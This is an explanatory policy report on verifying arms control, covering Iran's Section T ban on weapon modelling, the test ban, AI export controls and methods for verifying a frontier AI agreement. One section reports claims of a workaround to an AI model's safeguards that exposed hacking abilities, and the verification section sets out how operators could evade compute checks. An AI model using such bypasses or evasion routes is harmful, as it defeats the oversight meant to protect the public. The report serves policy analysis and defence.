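A few agreements have restricted design work, but none has included a reliable way to verify compliance with limits on calculations. The clearest case is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, which barred Iran from simulating nuclear weapons on computers. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans the explosions that show whether a design works but does not restrict simulation.

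### Where development begins

Arms control agreements have usually not restricted laboratory research. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't mention research. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade the superpowers to "develop" missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, but the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that development began with field tests. Laboratory work stayed legal, partly because satellites could not observe it.

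In 1991 the UN Security Council barred Iraq from nuclear weapons research, but Iraq had just lost a war. Iran negotiated limits on design work in exchange for sanctions relief.

### Section T

These limits are in Section T of the deal's first annex, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* reproduces. Iran agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
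- systems that detonate an explosive at many points at once, which an implosion bomb needs to squeeze its core evenly
- high-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines suited to studying such explosions
- neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start the chain reaction

Some of this equipment has other uses. Oil exploration laboratories, for example, use multi-point detonation. A joint commission of Iran, the six powers and the EU could therefore approve monitored, non-nuclear use of detonation systems, cameras and X-ray machines, but not of the computer models or the neutron sources.

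The deal is much more specific about how to check centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. For 20 years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to count and number every rotor tube, the part that spins. Section T does not mention the IAEA or require Iran to declare anything.

### Declaring research that uses no uranium

The IAEA already had some access to research through the Additional Protocol, an agreement it drew up in 1997 after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. About 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021.

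Ordinary nuclear inspections track uranium and plutonium. Under the Additional Protocol, a government must also describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, such as spinning an empty centrifuge, if it funds, authorises or controls the work. It must make "every reasonable effort" to find out about and report private research on enrichment and a few other sensitive subjects. Inspectors can ask to visit, usually with 24 hours' notice.

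Requiring countries to declare their activities can expose secret work. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The government said it had not known about the experiments.

But the protocol defines research by stages of the fuel cycle, from converting uranium to treating waste, and bomb design is not among them. It also exempts theoretical and basic science. A government would not have to declare a physicist's simulation of an implosion, and inspectors following up a suspicion would first have to know where to go.

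### Could anyone verify it?

In August 2017, Albright and Heinonen, a former UN weapons inspector and a former head of IAEA inspections, argued in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* that nobody was properly checking Section T. The IAEA had not mentioned the section in its reports until that June, and then only in a general sentence. Albright and Heinonen wanted Iran to declare the relevant sites and equipment, and inspectors to visit them routinely, as they visited enrichment plants. They found no public sign that the joint commission had approved two Russian high-speed cameras that Iran had bought through a German broker, or the work on multi-point detonation that Iran admitted doing for conventional weapons.

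The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, partly agreed. "Our tools are limited," he said in an interview reported in Reuters' *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over Section T. Western governments and the agency disagreed, and the Security Council had asked the agency to verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments under the deal.

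Defenders of the deal thought the problem was small. According to *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc 2017), the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95% of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could use the deal's access procedure. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days of a request for access, the joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The votes of five of the commission's eight members were enough to decide, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit.

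Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* added that a flat ban makes cheating easier to prove. If inspectors found an unapproved flash X-ray machine of the banned type, they would not have to show what Iran meant to do with it.

This argument works well for equipment but poorly for software. Section T bans only models that simulate *nuclear* devices, so an accuser has to show what a program is for, and some of the same physics is used to design conventional munitions. The 24-day limit also suits physical evidence better, because a technician can wipe a disk in an afternoon but uranium dust is hard to remove from a building in 24 days.

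Albright and Heinonen's plan would not have solved this either. All their specific evidence concerned explosives and cameras. If Iran had declared that it did no modelling, inspectors would have had no obvious way to check.

### What outsiders learned about Iran's earlier work

In its final assessment of Iran's work before the deal, the IAEA (2015) concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented".

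Most of the evidence came from other governments' intelligence. The agency also found passages and measurements in published Iranian papers that resembled those in the intelligence. Iran said the papers came from a doctoral student's research and that nobody in the country had ever modelled a nuclear weapon. It refused to discuss its models of conventional explosives because they were military secrets.

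Physical evidence was harder to erase. Satellite images suggested that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosives tests at the Parchin military site. After the IAEA asked to visit in 2012, Iran renovated the building, demolished five others and scraped the ground. When the agency's director general visited in September 2015, the chamber was gone. But the agency's analysis of samples from the site did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives.

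In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. Israeli officials showed only selected documents to Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, who could not authenticate them but found them convincing (*The Iran Nuclear Archive*, 2019). Iran says the documents are fake.

If the records stolen by spies are genuine, Iran had completed a bomb design by late 2003. In 2015 the IAEA had judged that the work never went beyond "feasibility and scientific studies". The world learned of the finished design about 15 years late, and only because of the theft. Over the same period, inspectors and intelligence agencies uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce fissile material.

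Iran had also hidden some large physical projects, including a tunnel at Parchin where it planned to make uranium bomb parts. American and Israeli intelligence knew of the tunnel but did not realise it was for nuclear work. In its practice work, Iran mostly used tungsten instead of uranium, apparently because uranium would have left traces. Outsiders were therefore good at finding efforts to produce uranium but much worse at finding the rest of the programme, including both the computer work and the underground work.

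The archive cannot show whether Iran obeyed Section T, because the documents largely end in the mid-2000s. Section T also did not expressly require Iran to surrender or destroy its old designs.

### How the ban ended

The United States left the deal in 2018, but the other parties stayed in it. In June 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining new information about computer modelling by Iranian scientists. Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024) reported that officials in both countries were divided over whether it was a sign of weapons work or a "blip". The Biden administration sent Iran a private warning (Axios' *Scoop* (2024)). Good intelligence and a flat ban were not enough to settle the disagreement over the modelling's purpose.

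In September 2024, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright alleged in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* that Iran was probably breaking the ban on modelling. They examined 157 papers by Iranian scientists, chosen from several hundred because they discussed relevant technology. The papers show that Iran had people with useful skills. They are weaker evidence of a violation, since the work had stated civilian or conventional military purposes, and the three researchers warn that cover stories for modelling are hard to detect.

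In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned a month later. The restored resolutions demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium but had no equivalent of Section T. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October, when Resolution 2231 had been due to expire. Supporters had counted Section T's lack of an expiry date among its strengths, but it did not outlast the rest of the agreement.

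The United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum in June 2026, after a war that began with American and Israeli strikes in February. The draft that American officials read to reporters required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). David Albright argued that inspectors would also need access to places where Iran had worked on the weapon itself (FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026)).

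### Banning the explosion and leaving the simulation

The test ban covers every nuclear explosion, however small, but not research, computer models or laboratory experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. It has not entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network is already operating, with more than 300 stations around the world.

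A one-kiloton underground nuclear explosion releases about 4 trillion joules in less than a millionth of a second. The shock travels through rock and across borders, and radioactive gases may leak out. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and seismic stations detected it within minutes. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from the test.

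A calculation can use as much energy as a nuclear explosion without anyone noticing. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Livermore weapons laboratory, draws about 30 megawatts, which adds up to a kiloton's worth of energy in about a day and a half. But it releases that energy slowly, as heat, and the heat is the same whether the machine is modelling a warhead or the weather. A state also doesn't need a supercomputer to design a bomb. The designers of the first atomic bombs used desk calculators and punched cards, so a limit on computing power low enough to prevent bomb design would ban every modern laptop.

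Very small explosions are also hard to detect. The United States alleges that China conducted a very low-yield test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*.

The United States invested heavily in simulation after it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Its laboratories commissioned a series of record-breaking computers, from a machine that passed a trillion operations a second in 1996 to El Capitan, which is more than a million times faster. They also built a giant laser to recreate some of the conditions inside a warhead. In other experiments, they set off chemical explosives around plutonium, using amounts and arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. France conducted its last six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for its own simulations.

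India refused to sign the treaty, partly because countries that had already tested could go on improving their weapons in the laboratory. This objection was reasonable, since American scientists can check their simulations against more than a thousand past tests, while a newcomer has none. But simulation has not fully replaced testing even for the United States, whose deployed warheads are still based on designs it tested before 1992. The ban therefore makes it harder to trust a new and complicated design, but does much less to stop a country from building a simple first bomb. The United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and South Africa built six without a nuclear test.

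### Choosing the stage

An arms control agreement can limit a weapon's design, testing, production or use. These stages don't always come in that order, and a state may skip testing.

| Rule applies to | Example | Evidence a violation leaves | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Section T | Files, published papers, the people involved | Often years later, if at all; about 15 years for Iran's 2003 design |
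| Testing | Nuclear test ban | Shock waves, radioactive gas | Minutes to weeks; possibly never for a tiny explosion |
| Production | Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Missing material, traces, buildings, purchases | Often within months at an inspected plant; years at a secret one |
| Use | Geneva Protocol | Victims, samples, weapon fragments | Days to weeks, after the harm |

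A ban on use is the easiest to check. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, UN inspectors confirmed within four weeks that the weapon was sarin, but the attack had already killed hundreds of people. A ban on design would give the most warning if anyone could detect violations in time.

States can tolerate a weak rule on design when a later stage is slow and visible, as producing fissile material usually is. Iran would have to move uranium that was under inspection before using it, and inspectors would notice, but it could then assemble a first weapon in small, ordinary buildings (FDD's *Steps to Weaponization*). Arnold and colleagues similarly concluded from the archive that limits on Iran's nuclear material matter even more if Iran knows more about building a bomb than outsiders had thought.

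A ban on design can still be a useful supplement because it imposes little burden and gives governments grounds to act when a defector or a stolen file reveals a violation. The danger is that they will act on ambiguous evidence, such as a physics paper with several possible uses.

Developers can test hacking tools on their own computers, so there is no slow, visible stage that an agreement could limit instead of design work. A rule on the tools' use may therefore be the only kind that outsiders can check. Frontier AI models do have such a stage, because developers must first train them on thousands of chips.

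## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

Early export controls on AI covered narrow tools. In January 2020 the United States began requiring a licence to export certain software for finding objects in satellite images, except to Canada. The rule covered only programs with all four of these functions: letting a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle; adjusting the examples for scale, colour and rotation; training a neural network on them; and searching other images for matches. The government put the software in a temporary category and planned to ask other countries to adopt the control.

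Specialised systems like this are the easiest AI to classify. SIPRI observes that arms makers often collect and label their own training data, which shows what the finished system is for. General-purpose models lack this evidence of purpose, and SIPRI thinks that controlling every transfer of them would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

In August 2020 China restricted exports of technology that recommends content to people by analysing their data. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to include the recommendation algorithm in a sale. When a deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to the new American-led company instead of selling it. The control gave Beijing a say in the deal because a single Chinese company held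 the algorithm and kept it secret.

### Weights above a threshold

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, issued the first American export control on general-purpose AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations whose weights the developer had not published.

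This compute threshold was a proxy for a model's capability, which is harder to define in a regulation. The bureau said that smaller models were already available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. But compute is an imperfect guide to capability. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and V3 scored close to leading American models of the time on many tests.

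Officials would normally have refused licences for most destinations. The bureau argued that even one diversion could be extremely dangerous, because whoever obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, which in 2025 included nearly all chips suitable for training such models.

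The rule exempted open weights, much as the Wassenaar lists exempt public-domain information. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Small companies could build products on open models, and independent researchers could study their dangers. People could also give an open model limited further training without making it subject to the controls.

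A second exemption let the threshold rise as open models improved. A closed model's weights needed no licence if the model was less capable than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal them. If any developer, including a Chinese company, had published a model that would normally take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would also have become exempt from the American control.

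Under the exemption, a company could have posted its weights online for everyone, including the Chinese army, without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a single customer in Brazil. The bureau accepted this because open models were then weaker than closed ones, and said it would keep watching the risks.

The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access, in which people use a model that runs on the developer's servers. The bureau presented this as a strength, because foreigners could benefit from the best models without holding the weights.

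Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The department formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. No exporter had to obey it, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted hosted access to two versions of one Anthropic model. The 2025 rule had not restricted this kind of access. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a smaller group.

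On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad.

The reported concern was hacking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the model's safeguards. Researchers had reportedly used this workaround to access abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working exploits. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, a newsletter by keepingpacenews, names the company as Amazon.

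Anthropic described something much milder in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The technique it had reviewed was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic acknowledged that no safeguard was perfect, but said testers had found no method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's account of the technique in an open letter.

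By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. An online account may show a location and a payment card, but neither proves nationality, and users can disguise their location. Many requests also came through other companies' software, which may serve staff of different nationalities through one connection.

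On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government was relying more on its knowledge of the users than on the safeguards.

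The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council.

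### Was the order justified?

The administration said it feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models. The director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If officials believed that anyone could get past the safeguards and obtain working attacks, they had a reason to act before the facts were settled, because the government could restore access later but could not undo an attack. Judges had used a similar argument to block the hydrogen bomb article and the gun files, and it was stronger here because no one else had the model yet.

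Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release a model. The Atlantic Council pointed to inconsistency within the government. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the company's models before release.

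It is hard to say who was right about the danger because the government has not published its evidence. The agreement that ended the dispute doesn't settle the question either, since better monitoring would be a sensible response to a real weakness but would also let both sides save face after a mistake.

### When is access an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau tell a company it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

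Such "is-informed" letters are routine in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular Chinese customers, as an article in Just Security explains. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, had suggested that the bureau could use a similar power to stop a company from sending an American AI model to a suspected missile developer. The June letter applied much more broadly, to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, although the regulation it cited concerns the intelligence services of a few states.

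The letter also broke with the bureau's own advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. People who use a hosted model receive answers to their questions, while the weights stay on the server. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June, but the letter treated access itself as a release of technology. The law defines technology as what is needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and the letter did not identify any such item for the models.

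The government might have argued that the models' answers were controlled information, since every answer reaches a user. The Harvard Law Review finds that the letter doesn't fit this theory, because it named the models and not their outputs, most of which did not exist yet. The bureau had also said previously that the mere ability to access controlled information is not a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, however, called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts murky in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

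Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded the 2018 act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The government withdrew the order a week later, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Lutnick may reimpose the restrictions at any time. There seems to be no public ruling, and the case may end inconclusively, as the encryption lawsuits did.

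Congress could settle part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit power over remote use of controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

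The bureau could also, as Mayer Brown suggests, define the models of concern in the same temporary category it used for satellite-imagery software in 2020. This would be more orderly, because every developer would know which models were controlled.

### Chips rented abroad

In November 2026 the bureau turned to a different kind of remote access, in which Chinese companies could rent time in other countries on the best AI chips, which they could not freely import. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, had already required buyers to screen remote users, but it did not cover data centres outside China.

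The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later begins serving such customers. The bureau says it fears that these customers could use the chips to train or run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It exempted systems that recommend products or posts, which it considers less dangerous.

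Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on well over twice that many chips, each with the same score as an H100.

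At the efficiency typical of large training runs, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they would fill 95 servers, each of which could run a copy of a model the size of V3. The threshold therefore limits training a frontier model much more than using one. To stop companies from splitting a large cluster on paper, the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one.

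Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

This rule has a firmer legal footing than the June letter because it controls the chips, which are physical exports, and attaches conditions to their use. The bureau could issue it without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. Even so, Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims contestable, particularly about data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule. Enforcement will depend on finding out who owns each customer, which a shell company can hide. The rule is only weeks old, so nobody can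 yet say how much Chinese access it will cut off.

### Licensing an answer

Existing law may already cover some of what a model writes. Export rules define controlled technology by its content, so a missile guidance design is controlled whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in American arms export rules. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the tests show that such answers are easy to get but not that they are correct.

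The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, because it decides who has access and what safeguards to install. The company can face civil penalties even if it meant no harm and the user tricked the model. The exemption for published information covers answers that repeat what is already public. It does not cover an unpublished design that the model puts together from scattered facts, because a private reply to one user is not publication.

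A company could hardly comply in full with these controls. Deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient. The company may be free to give an answer to a Canadian in Canada but might need a licence to give the same answer to a South African in the United States. The model has to reply within seconds to someone who may be lying about their nationality and location. Refusing every question that touches on a controlled subject would make the model much less useful to engineers and scientists.

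The article recommends concentrating on the most dangerous subjects and accepting that some controlled information will get through. That seems right, especially where foreign models would give the same answer. But American regulators have not yet issued authoritative guidance, so developers have to guess which answers could get them into trouble.

### After one leak

These four kinds of control differ in who can carry them out and in what a single failure costs.

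| What the rule covers | Who can enforce it | What happens after one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | The developer, by guarding its servers; prosecutors, after a transfer | The recipient can run, alter and copy the model indefinitely |
| Hosted access | The company running the model | The company can close the account or switch off the model |
| Model output | The same company, one answer at a time | The user keeps the answer, but the company can block similar requests |
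| Chips | Chip makers, exporters, customs officers and data centres | The chip keeps working, but the buyer has to smuggle or rent each additional one |

Controls on model weights work only until the weights are first leaked or published. After that, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see how the model is used. This is why the 2025 rule placed strict controls on closed weights and none on open ones.

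With hosted access, the company can watch how people use the model and correct its mistakes. If a user finds a way around a safeguard, the company can fix the safeguard for everyone the same day. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to study such attempts. But a company can do this only while it alone holds the weights. If someone steals them or the company publishes them, any competent host can offer the same model. Users can also save a model's answers and train another model on them.

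Smuggling chips is slow because each batch takes as much trouble as the first. Eight chips are enough to run one large model but not to train its successor. The chip maker can also refuse further sales to a data centre that breaks the rules, even one that no American court can reach.

### Is this the encryption story again?

These controls can look like a repeat of the 1990s, when the US government tried to license encryption software and PGP spread abroad anyway. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues more broadly that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist".

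The comparison fits weights files well because they spread the way PGP did. The 10²⁶ threshold might also have become outdated, as the 56-bit limit did, once developers learned to train better models with less computation.

Access to a hosted AI model can be cut off remotely, whereas nobody in Washington could have deleted PGP from a computer in Amsterdam. In June 2026, a single letter made two AI models unavailable worldwide in less than seven hours, because users had never held a copy. R Street's own principle helps explain this, since the models ran on physical servers that Anthropic controlled. Enforcing the order required the cooperation of only one company, which was subject to American law.

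As in the 1990s, a rule aimed at foreigners also hurt Americans, who lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Withdrawing a model also achieves little if people can switch to another that does the same thing. Anthropic said this was already true of the flaws in the government's report. For rarer abilities, the government may gain some time, but not much if open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

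Cutting off foreign users may also weaken Washington's power to do it again. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI. A foreign bank that lost access to a model for 18 days has a reason to choose one that Washington cannot turn off, such as an open model on its own servers.

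## Which verification methods could work for a frontier AI agreement?

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips, which inspectors could count. Governments could probably uncover a large secret project by tracking chips, questioning staff and spying, though perhaps not quickly. It is harder to find out what a declared data centre is doing without exposing its operator's secrets. Researchers tested parts of a solution in 2026, but only on a small scale.

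### What a verifier has to establish

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train or widely deploy a model on thousands of AI chips unless it has passed certain safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses how to check compliance with such rules. It leaves out smaller projects, because checking those could intrude on small companies and even home computers.

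As under New START, verification would begin with declarations, in which operators would report which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight, and the experience with yearly reports on biological laboratories supports this.

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task in two. The verifier has to check declared uses by confirming that the operator did the work it reported and that this work followed the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared uses by confirming that the declared data centres did nothing else and that no large data centre is missing from the declarations.

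An operator could cheat at any of these four points. It could report a climate simulation while training a model, or report a model that had failed its tests and hope the failure went unnoticed. It could run a secret job in a declared building, or put up an undeclared one. Evading one check is enough to cheat, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

Even perfect verification would achieve little if the rule itself is bad. A compute threshold is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

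### How many chips would a violator need?

Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American export rule of 2025, therefore needs about 29,000 of these chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, so about 13,000 would be enough. The power and cost figures below are rough.

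| For 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| Electricity, with servers and cooling | 40 megawatts | 27 megawatts |
| Price of the chips | $870 million at $30,000 each | $450 million at $35,000 each |

Either cluster would draw about as much power as the El Capitan supercomputer, so it would need a large electrical connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about data centres and their power sources in general. But the building would look much the same whatever the chips were doing, and many commercial data centres use more power.

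The purchase might be easier to trace, since very few companies make such chips. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but nobody has a complete register of the chips already in use. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so a register that missed one chip in fifty would omit enough for this training run. Governments also could not rely on cloud companies to report their customers, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers who own their chips do not use an intermediary.

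A violator could also use fewer chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of its V3 model, doubles the B200's peak speed and reduces the number needed to about 6,400. Also extending the training run from 100 days to a year reduces it to about 1,800, which would use less than 4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. The model would arrive late, but rivals that obeyed the agreement would not have advanced in the meantime.

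Violators might also use chips that nobody tracks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement with a compute threshold must specify which types of chip to track, but leaves open whether violators could use consumer graphics cards to break it.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle carry out all four checks, so the layers would back one another up.

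| Layer | How it works | Closest precedent | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The chip runs only approved system software, which keeps a signed record of its work | Phones that run only approved software | On sale in partial form, but probably not secure against a state | Nobody can repair some flaws after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices record samples or fingerprints of the data travelling between chips or out of the building | The sensor at a missile plant under the INF Treaty | Designs and an early pilot | Data can leave by other routes |
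| Analog sensors | Meters outside the chip show whether its power use fits the declared work | Growth-media accounting in Iraq | Laboratory trials | Inefficient work can look like hidden work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations privately, with protection and rewards | Financial regulators' reward schemes | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | UN inspections in Iraq | Could start soon | Staff can rehearse a false story |
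| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The discovery of Iran's nuclear archive | Already in use | Agencies may be unable to share their evidence |

### Inside the chip

Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log every job and sign the log with a key stored in the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secret data inside a chip and see only an agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

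These features could provide the most detailed evidence, but that evidence would come from the chips the verifier doubts. Baker and colleagues think current versions are unlikely to be robust. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high security certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed with an update, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

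The United States and China would each have to trust chips that the other side's companies might have designed. Some proposals would also make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence. This would enforce the rule as well as verify compliance, but a government might see it as a way for a rival to shut down its data centres. That fear is understandable, since Washington made two Anthropic models unavailable worldwide in June 2026.

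### Wires and meters

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can inspect them and technicians can fit them to existing machines. But network taps would have to record selectively, because a tap on a server might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware.

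*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that leave the data centre. A device would compute a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but stops matching if anyone alters the data. The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. The verifier would then pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a program would compare it with the declared work.

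If the operator has misreported a fraction f of the records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total amount of traffic. The verifier needs about 320,000 checks for the same chance if only one record in 100,000 is false.

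A splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything the device sent to the verifier, so the two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. It would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables, but it would not prevent the training. An employee could still carry the results out, because a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on one portable drive. The building would therefore also need guards and searches.

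Analog sensors are meant to detect undeclared work inside the building. In principle, the verifier can add up the hours the chips were active and compare them with the declared work. Suppose an operator runs the 29,000 chips in the example for 100 days but declares only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It may have hidden another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or its software may have run the chips at 24% of their peak speed instead of 40%. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the operator hid work. Inspectors can still use it to decide what to ask about, as with Iraq's missing growth media.

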